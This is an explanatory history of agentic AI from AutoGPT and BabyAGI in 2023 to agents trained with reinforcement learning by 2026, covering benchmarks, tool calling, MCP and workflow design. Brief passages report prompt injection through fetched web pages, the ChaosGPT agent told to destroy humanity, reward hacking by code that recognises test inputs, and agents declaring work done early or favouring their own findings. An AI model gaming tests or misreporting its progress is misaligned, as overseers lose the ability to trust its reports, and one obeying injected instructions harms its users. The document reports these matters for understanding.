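# The rise of "agentic AI": from AutoGPT and BabyAGI to industry use, 2023 to 2026

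## Spring 2023: how AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked and why they failed

"Agentic AI" is a loose name for software in which a language model chooses the next steps towards a goal and ordinary code carries them out. The idea became widely known in spring 2023 through two small open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Both ran GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, in a loop with little human direction. Neither was reliable enough to do much useful work. By 2026, agents built on a similar loop were writing software and operating computers.

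A language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces a continuation of whatever text it receives. On its own, it cannot open a web page or save a file. It also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any information about earlier events must be included in the new text. The context window is the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once, and AutoGPT's developers worked to a limit of about 4,000 words.

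To make such a program act, a developer asks it for a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that names an action and its arguments, such as a web search and the words to search for. Ordinary software reads the tool call, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next prompt. The repeated cycle of choosing an action, running it and feeding back the result is called the agent loop. The software around the model, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules, is called the scaffold or harness. "Agent" has many other meanings in computing, but for these programs it means a system in which the model itself decides which steps to take and which tools to use.

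The loop had a precedent in *ReAct* (2022), a paper in which Yao and colleagues had a model alternate between written reasoning and action. They did this by adding "thoughts" to the set of actions the model could choose from. A thought only adds to the text from which the model continues. An action, such as looking something up on Wikipedia or picking up a mug in a text game, fetches or changes something outside that text, and the scaffold appends the result. Yao and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, its success rates were 34 and 10 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of models that had learned by imitation or by reinforcement learning (training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score).

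Those worked examples mattered more than the format. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples and the task, not to the alternation of thought and action. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt the results. AutoGPT adopted the written thoughts but left out the worked examples, which may be part of why it did badly.

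### BabyAGI

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. A friend named the prototype "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). On 28 March 2023, Nakajima published *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, a description of the design that GPT-4 had written from the code. He then published a pared-down script of 140 lines.

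The software company LangChain soon rebuilt the program with its own library, and LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* prints the prompts in full. A user supplies an objective and a first task, by default "Make a todo list". The program then repeats five steps:

1. It takes the first task off the list.
2. An execution call sends the model the objective, the task and the names of up to five related earlier tasks. Whatever text comes back counts as the result.
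3. The program stores that result in a vector database. This converts each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a program can then search by meaning.
4. A creation call gives the model the latest result and the unfinished tasks, and asks for new tasks that do not overlap with them.
5. A prioritisation call asks the model to put the list in order, with an instruction not to remove anything.

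No step checked whether the program had met the objective. Each cycle removed one task from the list and usually added several, so the list tended to grow until the user stopped the program or it reached a preset number of rounds. Nakajima's text had listed this as a risk. The memory was also more limited than it sounds, because in LangChain's version the database search gave the execution call only the names of earlier tasks, not their results.

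As Kahn noted, Nakajima's original did not act on its answers. LangChain described the agent as one that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks", and the sample run in its guide shows this. The objective was a weather report for San Francisco. The model had no access to weather data, but it produced a forecast range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, then a range of 60 to 70 one task later. By then the list had grown from one task to nine.

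A search tool gave the program the data it had lacked but did not stop it from generating unnecessary tasks. LangChain's *BabyAGI* documents a run in which the first reply already contained a passable summary of the day's weather, yet the program continued for all ten rounds. None of its ten tasks was to write the weather report. It looked up the average wind speed over the past month twice and got different answers (3.2 and 2.7 metres per second). It also recorded a task to draw a graph as done when it had only written a sentence describing the graph.

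### AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh and founder of Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023. The program prompted GPT-4 for one command at a time, without keeping a separate task list, and came with working tools.

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, and AutoGPT inserted these into a long prompt. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces the full text, which a user captured on 18 April. In this example, the agent is named Entrepreneur-GPT, its role is to develop and run businesses, and its first goal is to increase net worth. It includes a warning that short-term memory is short, so the model should save important information to files. The prompt then lists 19 commands, including searching the web, finding the answer to a question on a web page, reading and writing files, running Python code and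 starting other GPT agents for simple jobs. There is also a command to do nothing and one to declare the task complete, which shuts the program down.

The prompt ends by demanding a reply in JSON, a text format for structured data. One part, "thoughts", has fields for reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and a summary for the user. The other part is the tool call, for instance:

`"command": {"name": "google", "args": {"input": "vegan chocolate recipes"}}`

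AutoGPT read the command and ran it, but by default it first waited for the user's permission. According to the instructions in an early copy of *Auto-GPT*, the user typed "NEXT COMMAND" after each action. A "continuous mode" removed that check and came with a warning that the program might run forever.

Long runs did not fit into the context window, so AutoGPT needed a memory. According to *Decoding Auto-GPT*, the program embedded the input and output of every cycle, stored the embeddings in a vector database, and had GPT-4 summarize past actions for the next prompt. Records of earlier steps therefore passed through a similarity search and then a summary, and either could lose an important detail.

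LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times* shows a real run of the loop, using a re-implementation of Richards's program with GPT-4. The goal was a table of the Boston Marathon's winning times for the five years ending in 2022. On the first turn, the model issued a web search. On the second, it wrote in its "thoughts" that the search had been too vague and that it should query a web page next, but the command it gave was another search. On the third, it queried Wikipedia's list of winners.

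The work was nearly done by then, but the run took six more turns. The model wrote the table to a file, wrote the same table to a second file, and then wrote it to a third with an added row for the cancelled 2020 race. It displayed the third file twice before finishing. In seven of the nine turns, the field for self-criticism contained only "None". The final table was correct for the men's race but omitted the women's race.

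### Reception

Xiao wrote in a blog post for the software company Jina AI that AutoGPT gained 44,000 GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark a project or show approval, in seven days. By 21 April it had more than 100,000. Users posted videos of agents looking for sales prospects or preparing podcasts. Someone built ChaosGPT, an AutoGPT agent instructed to destroy humanity and attain immortality, among other things. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile messages on Twitter, but caused no harm.

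People who looked for results found few. Xiao judged the program unsuitable for real-world use, and Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that such general-purpose agents could do little beyond making lists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that it had achieved "absolutely nothing", then acknowledged that some users found it quicker than a chatbot for market research. The notes to Richards's own project, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, had described it as "just an experiment" and asked anyone who got it to perform well in a complex business setting to share the results.

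### Two tests

Two groups of researchers went beyond anecdotes that year and ran proper tests. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested AutoGPT on WebShop and ALFWorld, which Yao and colleagues had also used. WebShop holds about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent receives a request, such as a folding storage box in faux leather of a given size, and succeeds only if it buys an item that matches on product, attributes, options and price. Yang and colleagues used the first 50 WebShop requests, with a limit of 20 steps each, and 134 ALFWorld games, with a limit of 35. They ran AutoGPT once per task and added one to three examples of tool use to the prompt because it had performed poorly without any.

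With GPT-4, AutoGPT succeeded on 24% of the shopping tasks and 48.5% of the household tasks, compared with 22.7% and 30.6% for small models trained on demonstrations. The 1.3-point difference in shopping is too small to be meaningful, but the household lead is real. AutoGPT bought something in 68% of the shopping runs, and about two-thirds of those purchases were wrong.

Most of what AutoGPT could do came from the model inside it. On the household tasks, the same scaffold scored 7.5% with the older GPT-3.5 and 8.2% with Anthropic's Claude of the time. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero on both benchmarks, and on the shopping tasks it could not keep to the reply format.

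Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) published a harder test, *GAIA*, in November. It has 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious, each with one short answer that should not appear in plain text on the web. One asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne patients. Two more people answered each question independently to check that it was unambiguous, and they got 92% right. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions have no limit on either.

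| System | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT did better than plain GPT-4 on the easiest questions (Level 1) but worse on Level 2, where it answered only one of 245 questions correctly. (Mialon and colleagues write that it also did worse on Level 1, but their scores contradict this.) Across all three levels, the two scored almost the same, with 4.7% for AutoGPT and 4.2% for GPT-4. AutoGPT took 7.6 minutes on average to answer a Level 1 question, compared with about 11 seconds for GPT-4 alone and 6.8 minutes for a person. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 was partly to blame for its weak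 results and wanted a re-test. GPT-4 with plugins did far better, so tools clearly helped, but a person had picked the right plugins for each question, while AutoGPT had to choose its own tools.

### Why the runs went wrong

The most visible failure was that agents got stuck in loops. A model is likely to repeat a step if its prompt doesn't show that it has already tried it, and the three marathon files are a mild example. Mowshowitz thought loops would be easy to fix and expected obvious remedies to help at least somewhat with distraction. Lost context made both problems worse. Once the early steps no longer fit in the context window, the agent could see only what its memory search returned. That search selected events by similarity, so it did not return them in order or show which were finished.

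Every turn of a loop also cost money. OpenAI at the time charged at least $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) of GPT-4 input. A step that filled AutoGPT's 4,000-word allowance cost about $0.16 for the input alone, and fifty such steps cost $8, whether or not they made progress. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk of these programs.

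Compounding error is the least visible of the problems and the hardest to engineer away. Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p. If errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, an agent completes about 36% of 20-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks. Raising p to 0.99 increases the 20-step figure to 82%, so small gains in a model's reliability can greatly increase how many tasks an agent finishes.

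The GAIA scores allow a rough check of simple compounding, under which doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. Level 2 questions take roughly twice as many steps as Level 1. GPT-4 with plugins scored 30.3% on Level 1, which predicts 9.2% on Level 2, close to the 9.7% it scored. AutoGPT scored 14.4% on Level 1, which predicts 2.1%, but it scored only 0.4% on Level 2. AutoGPT's success rate therefore seems to have fallen faster than simple compounding predicts, though this is weak evidence because the levels differ in more than length.

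The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them, and both assumptions are doubtful. Errors are seldom independent, because some tasks are hard throughout and others are easy. Failures therefore cluster in the hard tasks, and more runs finish without an error than pⁿ predicts. The assumption of no recovery matters more. An agent loop feeds results back to the model, so the model can try something else after a failed command or an unhelpful page. If it catches four errors in five and retries once with the same 95% chance of success, the reliability of a step becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the chance of getting through 20 steps rises from 36% to about 79%.

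Yao and colleagues had claimed this benefit for ReAct, where Wikipedia look-ups kept an early mistake from spreading through the rest of the reasoning. In the marathon run, the third turn corrected the second in the same way. But feedback helps only if it comes from outside the model and the model recognises the error it reveals. Without tools, BabyAGI had no outside source, so it stored an invented temperature as an ordinary result. AutoGPT had outside sources but often misjudged them, as its wrong purchases in the shop suggest.

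### The alignment debate

AutoGPT also set off an argument among people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Many had hoped that language models would stay tools that answer questions and have no goals. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, hobbyists had wrapped it in code that gave it goals, including, in one case, destroying humanity.

Mowshowitz was nonetheless glad that it had happened early. He worried about an "agent overhang", in which everyone held off until someone eventually built an agent around a far more capable model, and a dangerous agent appeared all at once. If weak agents came first, capability would rise gradually and people would get warnings while mistakes still did little harm. This argument assumes that nobody could have prevented people from building such agents, for which he considered ChaosGPT good evidence, and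 that people would heed the warnings.

Sarah Constantin, in an essay that Mowshowitz discussed, doubted that these programs would lead to dangerous agents. She argued that such an agent would need a causal model of the world and goals that stay fixed when its way of describing the world changes. She expected neither in the 2020s. Mowshowitz replied that the commercial reward for solving both problems was enormous and that years of tinkering with wrappers might well supply what was missing. For the near term, he predicted that "overhyped" would be the right word, that the useful agents would be narrower and less autonomous than AutoGPT, and that the next generation of models would make them much more robust.

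Others thought the design itself gave reason for hope. In an April 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Seth Herd expected loops of this kind to make models considerably more capable. He also thought they would be easier to align than other designs, because they take their goals and do much of their reasoning in English. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, develops this argument in full. The paper argues that a reinforcement learning agent gets its goals from a numerical score. Its designers may choose the wrong score, or the agent may learn to pursue something that only correlated with a high score in training, and in either case they cannot easily tell what it is pursuing. A language agent's goal is written as a sentence, which the model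 interprets with a good deal of common sense about what people mean, and anyone can read its plan.

The main objection is that the model produces the action, not the sentence, and the written plan may be a poor guide to what the model will output next. In the second turn of the marathon run, for example, the model wrote in its "thoughts" that it should use one tool but named another in the command, though this did no harm. A readable goal also doesn't help when the person who writes it means harm, as with ChaosGPT. The argument was strongest for agents like those of 2023, in which the goal was written in a prompt for a model that nobody had trained to pursue goals over many steps. It weakened somewhat when developers began to apply reinforcement learning to multi-step tasks, because they were again using a numerical score to train the agent.

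## 2023 to 2024: tool calling, the word "agentic", and Anthropic's line between workflows and agents

AutoGPT prompted the model for tool calls and then had to parse whatever came back. On 13 June 2023, less than three months after AutoGPT's release, OpenAI made this technique a supported feature called function calling.

### Function calling

With function calling, a developer sends the model a machine-readable description of each tool along with the user's message. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes a weather tool that takes a location and a temperature unit. When a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model either answers in text or returns a call to the tool, which is a JSON object with the tool's name and arguments. If it returns a call, the developer's program runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, as AutoGPT did.

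Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, described OpenAI's tool-calling feature in his note *OpenAI* as effectively an implementation of ReAct. OpenAI had further trained two models to detect when a request needed a tool and to write the arguments in the declared format, whereas AutoGPT relied on instructions alone for both.

Function calling replaced the part of AutoGPT's prompt that set out the reply format and made the replies easier to parse. OpenAI said the method was more reliable but published no error rates. The model could still pick the wrong tool, and the developer still had to supply the loop and the memory. The same release eased the memory problem a little by adding a version of GPT-3.5 that could take in about 20 pages of text, four times the standard amount.

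OpenAI also warned that a model can follow instructions contained in text that a tool fetches, such as a web page. Someone had already built a working demonstration of this security problem. OpenAI advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before sending an email, posting online or buying something. This meant fewer interruptions than in AutoGPT, which by default had asked before every command, but it relied on developers to know which actions were risky.

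### The Model Context Protocol

Developers still had to write the code that connected each tool. AutoGPT's commands were built into AutoGPT, so other programs could not use them without adapting them. If ten applications each need to reach twenty services, developers may have to write 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, they need only 30 implementations, one for each application and service.

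Anthropic released such a protocol in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a "server" as a program that makes a service such as Google Drive, Slack or a database available, and a "client" as the AI application that connects to it. Willison's own *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that each server can present a list of its tools, and the model can then make requests to that server. The protocol works alongside function calling. The model produces a tool call as before, and the application passes it to the right server. Users could therefore add tools without rewriting the program, whereas AutoGPT had relied on a built-in menu of commands.

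Anthropic's competitors also adopted the protocol. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it by December 2025, when Anthropic gave the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation. The blog also reported 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits. Automated software builds can download the same kit many times, so support from rival companies is better evidence than the download count that the protocol had become a standard.

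A long list of tools also takes up more of the context window, because each tool comes with a description. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) lists bloated tool sets among the most common failures. If an engineer cannot tell which of two tools fits a situation, the model probably can't either.

### What "agentic" meant

Among people who study the risks of AI, "agentic" described systems that pursue goals. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), which came out a month before AutoGPT, treats agency as a matter of degree and associates it with four characteristics:

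- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions over a long period.

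A system can rank high on one of these four properties and low on another. AutoGPT worked from very loose goals, and its user could make its impact more direct by switching on continuous mode, but it planned badly. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, used the same four properties and noted that "AI agent" still had no widely accepted definition.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, brought the word "agentic" to a much larger audience of developers. In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, a newsletter piece from March 2024, he predicted that "agent workflows" might drive more progress that year than the next generation of models. He named four patterns: reflection (the model reviews its own work), tool use, planning, and collaboration between several agents.

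His evidence came from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of them in one attempt and GPT-4 solved 67.0%, but GPT-3.5 in an agent loop solved up to 95.1%. That top figure came from the best of several methods, and short exercises suit revision because a program can run the code and report what failed. On GAIA's questions, AutoGPT's loop had added almost nothing to GPT-4's score.

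Ng explained his choice of word that June, in *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*. He had heard people debate whether particular systems counted as agents and thought it a waste of effort. A program that prompted a model once was clearly not an agent, and one that planned, used tools and worked through many steps clearly was, but many useful systems fell between the two. The adjective let people call a system agentic to some degree and get on with building it. Ng added that he was more likely to read an article about "agentic" workflows because mainly technical people used the word "(for now!)", so it was less likely to be "marketing fluff". But on 29 June, SiliconANGLE's *Gen AI is passé. Enter the age of agentic AI* (2024) was already promoting "agentic AI" to businesses.

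Ng's scale measures how a system works. A high place on it is little evidence of the lasting goals that worried the risk researchers, because running in a loop with tools does not show that a system has goals of its own. AutoGPT's goals were lines of text that the scaffold put into every prompt, and a user could replace "increase net worth" with a request for recipes without changing the model. This dependence on the prompt becomes visible in long runs. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which Claude gradually loses parts of the original objective because each summary of the earlier text drops some detail. Training could still give a model tendencies that persist whatever the prompt contains, but researchers would have to compare its behaviour across many different prompts to find out.

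### "Building effective agents"

By late 2024, developers used "agent" for anything from a chatbot with a search tool to a program that worked unattended. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang published that December, sorted these systems by what controls the order of the steps. Schluntz and Zhang call all of them "agentic systems", but distinguish workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they do the task.

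Anthropic has since edited the page, which now mentions Claude models from autumn 2025. But the definitions still match those Willison quoted when the post came out, in a note also titled *Building effective agents*.

Workflows and agents are both built from what Schluntz and Zhang call an "augmented LLM", a model with tools, memory and retrieval (searching a collection of documents for text to put in the prompt). Willison welcomed the term because he had seen people call an augmented LLM by itself an agent. Schluntz and Zhang then describe five workflow patterns. The last column of the table below applies their distinction between workflows and agents to each pattern.

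| Workflow | How it runs | Example | What the model decides about the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each call works on the previous call's output, and code can check the result in between | Write marketing copy, then translate it | Nothing |
| Routing | A model or other classifier sorts the input, and code sends it down a matching branch | Separate refund requests from technical questions | Which branch to take |
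| Parallelization | Several calls run at once, on different parts of a task or on the same task for a vote, and code combines the results | Have several prompts look for security holes in the same code | Nothing |
| Orchestrator-workers | A central model splits up the task, gives the parts to other calls and combines their results | Change many files in a program | Which subtasks to create |
| Evaluator-optimizer | One call writes and another criticises, in a loop | Translate a literary text | Whether to go another round |

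Chaining takes longer than a single call but makes each call easier, and checks between calls can catch errors before they compound. For example, if code rejects a bad outline, the model never writes a document from it. The evaluator-optimizer loop is useful only if there are clear criteria and the model can give feedback that improves the result.

In Schluntz and Zhang's account, an agent starts from a command or a conversation with the user. Once the task is clear, it plans and works independently. At each step it needs "ground truth" from outside the model, such as tool output or the results of code it has run, to judge its progress. It can pause to ask a person for input at checkpoints or when it gets stuck. The run usually ends when the task is complete, but developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of turns.

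Apart from the checkpoints, most of this would have been familiar to an AutoGPT user, and Schluntz and Zhang write that agents are typically just models using tools in a loop. Their advice is mostly about when to avoid using an agent. For many applications, a single model call with retrieved text and a few worked examples is enough. Workflows suit well-defined tasks, while agents suit open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more and their errors can compound, so developers should test them extensively in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. Schluntz and Zhang also suggest starting without a framework (a ready-made library for building agents), because frameworks can hide the prompts and replies. Their advice is based on experience with dozens of customer teams, and the post includes no measurements comparing workflows with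 agents.

Schluntz and Zhang give their most concrete advice about tools, recommending that developers put as much effort into the interface between model and tool as designers put into interfaces for people. Some formats are needlessly hard for a model to write. In a "diff", a standard list of changes to a file, the model must give the number of lines that will change before it writes them. While building an agent to fix software bugs, Anthropic's engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

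In the clearest example, the model made mistakes with relative file paths such as `src/main.py` once it had moved out of the project's main folder, because where these paths point depends on the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and point to the same place from any folder, and the model then used the tool "flawlessly". In the compounding formula, this raised the reliability of every step that used a file, without any change to the model.

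### One refund request, three designs

Refunds appear twice in the post, once as a branch in a routing workflow and once as an action for a customer support agent. Suppose a customer who ordered two kettles at $40 each writes to the shop: "My kettle arrived cracked and I'd like my money back." The table shows how three designs handle the request.

| Design | Step | Who chose this step |
|---|---|---|
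| Single call | Code looks up the order and puts it in a prompt with the message and the refund policy | Programmer |
| | The model drafts a reply for a member of staff, who decides on the refund | Programmer |
| Routing workflow | Code asks a model to label the message as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem | Programmer |
| | The message goes to the refund branch | Model, from three options |
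| | Code checks the order against the policy and refunds $80 | Programmer |
| | A second model call writes the reply | Programmer |
| Agent | The model looks up the order and finds two kettles | Model |
| | It asks the customer how many are cracked | Model |
| | The customer answers "one", and the model requests a refund of $40 | Model |
| | Code checks the amount against a $100 limit and pays | Programmer |
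| | The model writes a reply and ends the run | Model |

The routing workflow paid $40 too much because its programmer had not foreseen an order in which only one of two items was broken. The agent handled the case without a rule for it. But the programmer can fix the workflow for every customer by adding one rule, while the agent may not ask next time. The agent's model also made four choices, while the workflow's made one. If each choice is right 95% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, the agent gets all four right in about 81% of cases, compared with 95% for the workflow.

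The $100 limit shows that an agent's programmer keeps some control. The model chooses when to request a refund, but ordinary code controls whether it is paid.

### Where the line blurs

Orchestrator-workers is the hardest pattern to classify as a workflow or an agent. Schluntz and Zhang call it a workflow, but they also write that the orchestrator determines the subtasks, which sounds like a model directing its own process. Their classification makes sense if the programmer has fixed the sequence, so that the orchestrator plans once, the workers run, and the orchestrator combines their results. The model then chooses the subtasks but cannot add a stage. If the orchestrator can read the workers' results, start more workers and decide when to stop, it is running an agent loop with the workers as its tools.

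Anthropic's later products moved in that direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a "lead agent" that works out a search strategy and launches sub-agents in parallel. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the pattern "orchestrator-subagent", and its lead agent decides how to approach the task and may do some of it itself. Anthropic had earlier classed much the same arrangement as a workflow rather than a team of agents.

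Cases like this favour Ng's scale. Even within the five workflows, the model's role ranges from deciding nothing to choosing all the subtasks. But the scale does not define what it measures. A fixed script that makes a model draft, criticise and revise an essay uses one of Ng's agentic patterns, though the model chooses none of the steps. Anthropic's distinction is more useful to someone who has to fix a system, because it shows whether to look for a mistake in the code or in the model's choices. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, since Anthropic also counts workflows as agentic and reserves only the noun "agent" for systems that choose their own steps.

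Neither approach tracks risk very well. The routing workflow in the refund example pays out money with no person involved, whereas an agent that only drafts replies can't issue refunds. The workflow therefore ranks higher on directness of impact, one of the four characteristics from 2023.

### Willison's definition

Willison's main complaint about "agent" was that people who used the word assumed everyone else shared their definition. He had collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which an AI model sorted into 13 groups at his request. The problem was older than language models. He quotes a 1994 text in which the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge reported that his field found the question of what an agent is embarrassing.

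In September 2025, Willison (2025) settled on a definition in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writing that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal implies a stopping condition and may come from a user or another model. He denied that such agents can form their own goals. AutoGPT qualifies despite its poor results, because the definition does not require an agent to perform well. Nakajima's original BabyAGI does not qualify because it had no tools.

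Engineers had largely converged on this meaning, but others had not. Willison singled out OpenAI, which used "agent" for a browser feature in ChatGPT and for a programming kit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the word for systems that do work for people "independently". Less than three weeks later, Willison (2025) found a similarly loose definition in OpenAI's press material. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the engineers' meaning. It defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt, and sums up an agentic LLM as a model plus a harness.

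### How Anthropic's advice has changed

By September 2025, Anthropic had "gravitated towards" a simpler definition of agents as models autonomously using tools in a loop. It kept its main recommendation and, in its context engineering post, expected "do the simplest thing that works" to remain its best advice.

In 2024, Anthropic advised developers to begin with a single model call and to build workflows or agents only if that fell short. Its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) instead tells them to try a single agent first and to split the task into a workflow only if the agent can't handle it reliably. Each step of the workflow may then be an agent itself. The 2026 guidance also reduces the workflow patterns to three that cover most uses: sequential, parallel and evaluator-optimizer. Starting with an agent fits Anthropic's view that more capable models can recover from errors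 and need less supervision.

In late May 2026, Anthropic released "dynamic workflows", a feature that doesn't fit neatly into its original distinction between workflows and agents. Claude writes a script that coordinates other copies of the model, and ordinary code then runs the script. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, one script can direct tens to hundreds of these subagents. In its 2024 definitions, Anthropic assumed that a programmer would write any path set in code. With dynamic workflows, the model designs the path, as in an agent, but code fixes it during the run, as in a workflow.

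The engineers who built the feature give practical reasons for combining the two. In a long run, Claude may declare a job done after 35 of 50 items, or favour its own findings when asked to check them. A script can count the items and assign the checking to a separate subagent. Combining them can also use far more tokens, and the engineers, echoing earlier advice, say that most ordinary coding tasks do not need a panel of five reviewers.

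## From late 2024: agents trained to write code and operate computers

Anthropic could advise developers in 2026 to try a single agent first because models had improved far more than the loop that called them. GPT-4, which AutoGPT used, had been trained mostly to predict human text, with some further training on single replies. It had little training on tasks of thirty steps, in which an early mistake changes everything that follows. From late 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks.

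*How a big shift in training LLMs led to a capability explosion* (2025), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, describes this change. Lee illustrates the weakness of imitation with an experiment by the researcher Stéphane Ross, in which a network learned to steer in a racing game by copying a person. The network drove well until it drifted slightly off course. The person had rarely been in that position, so the network had few examples of how to recover. Its errors grew until it left the track. AutoGPT's errors compounded for a similar reason.

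Reinforcement learning lets a model make its own mistakes and scores the results. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Willison quotes, described training on "automatically verifiable rewards", scores a program can compute, as the major new stage of 2025. Most research had applied reinforcement learning to problems that a model answers in a single response, such as mathematics. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) extended it to software work, where the computer responds to every action.

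### One training episode

*Agent-RLVR* describes the parts of such an episode: a real bug report from GitHub, a working copy of the project in an isolated container, and two kinds of tests. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) uses regression tests to check that existing features still work and focused tests to check that the bug is gone. Suppose the report concerns a calendar program that rejects 29 February 2024. An episode might go like this:

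1. The training software starts the container and gives the model the bug report, along with tools to read files, edit them and run commands.
2. The model searches the project for the date-checking code and opens the file. The contents go into its context window.
3. It adds a rule that every fourth year is a leap year and runs the existing tests. One fails, because the program now accepts 29 February 1900, which never existed.
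4. The model reads the error message, adds the exception for century years, runs the tests again and submits its work.
5. The training software runs both sets of tests and gives the attempt a score of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

The update compares several attempts at the same bug. In the family of methods that Golubev and colleagues used, attempt i with score Rᵢ gets an "advantage" of

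Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the text from successful attempts, including tool calls, more likely and the text from failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves in some attempts but not all.

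This calculation gives the mistaken edit in step 3 the same credit as the repair in step 4, because both belong to the same successful attempt. But over thousands of bugs, attempts that include a check and a repair pass more often than attempts that stop at the first edit, so training makes checking and repairing more common.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that the open system DeepSWE learned with task completion as its only reward, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 environments in parallel. The tests are the method's weak point, because a model can pass them by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Training then reinforces this behaviour, which is a form of "reward hacking".

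### Training, context and scaffold

Golubev and colleagues showed the effect of training unusually clearly, because they started from one open model, Qwen2.5-72B. It solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. Fine-tuning on its own successful attempts raised that to 20%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 39%. On two batches of newer problems, which the model was less likely to have seen in its training text, it solved 35% and 31%, about as many as some larger models.

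Results for the leading commercial models are harder to interpret because their developers changed many things at once. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the release of the first "reasoning" models in 2024, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks that are hard to check. Large increases in reinforcement learning did not bring a sudden leap. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged that progress on software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

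Context windows also grew over the same period. AutoGPT worked within about 4,000 words, while by August 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could handle a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. With a longer window, an agent no longer has to pass every early step through a similarity search and a summary. Longer windows also allow longer training episodes, so their separate effect is hard to isolate.

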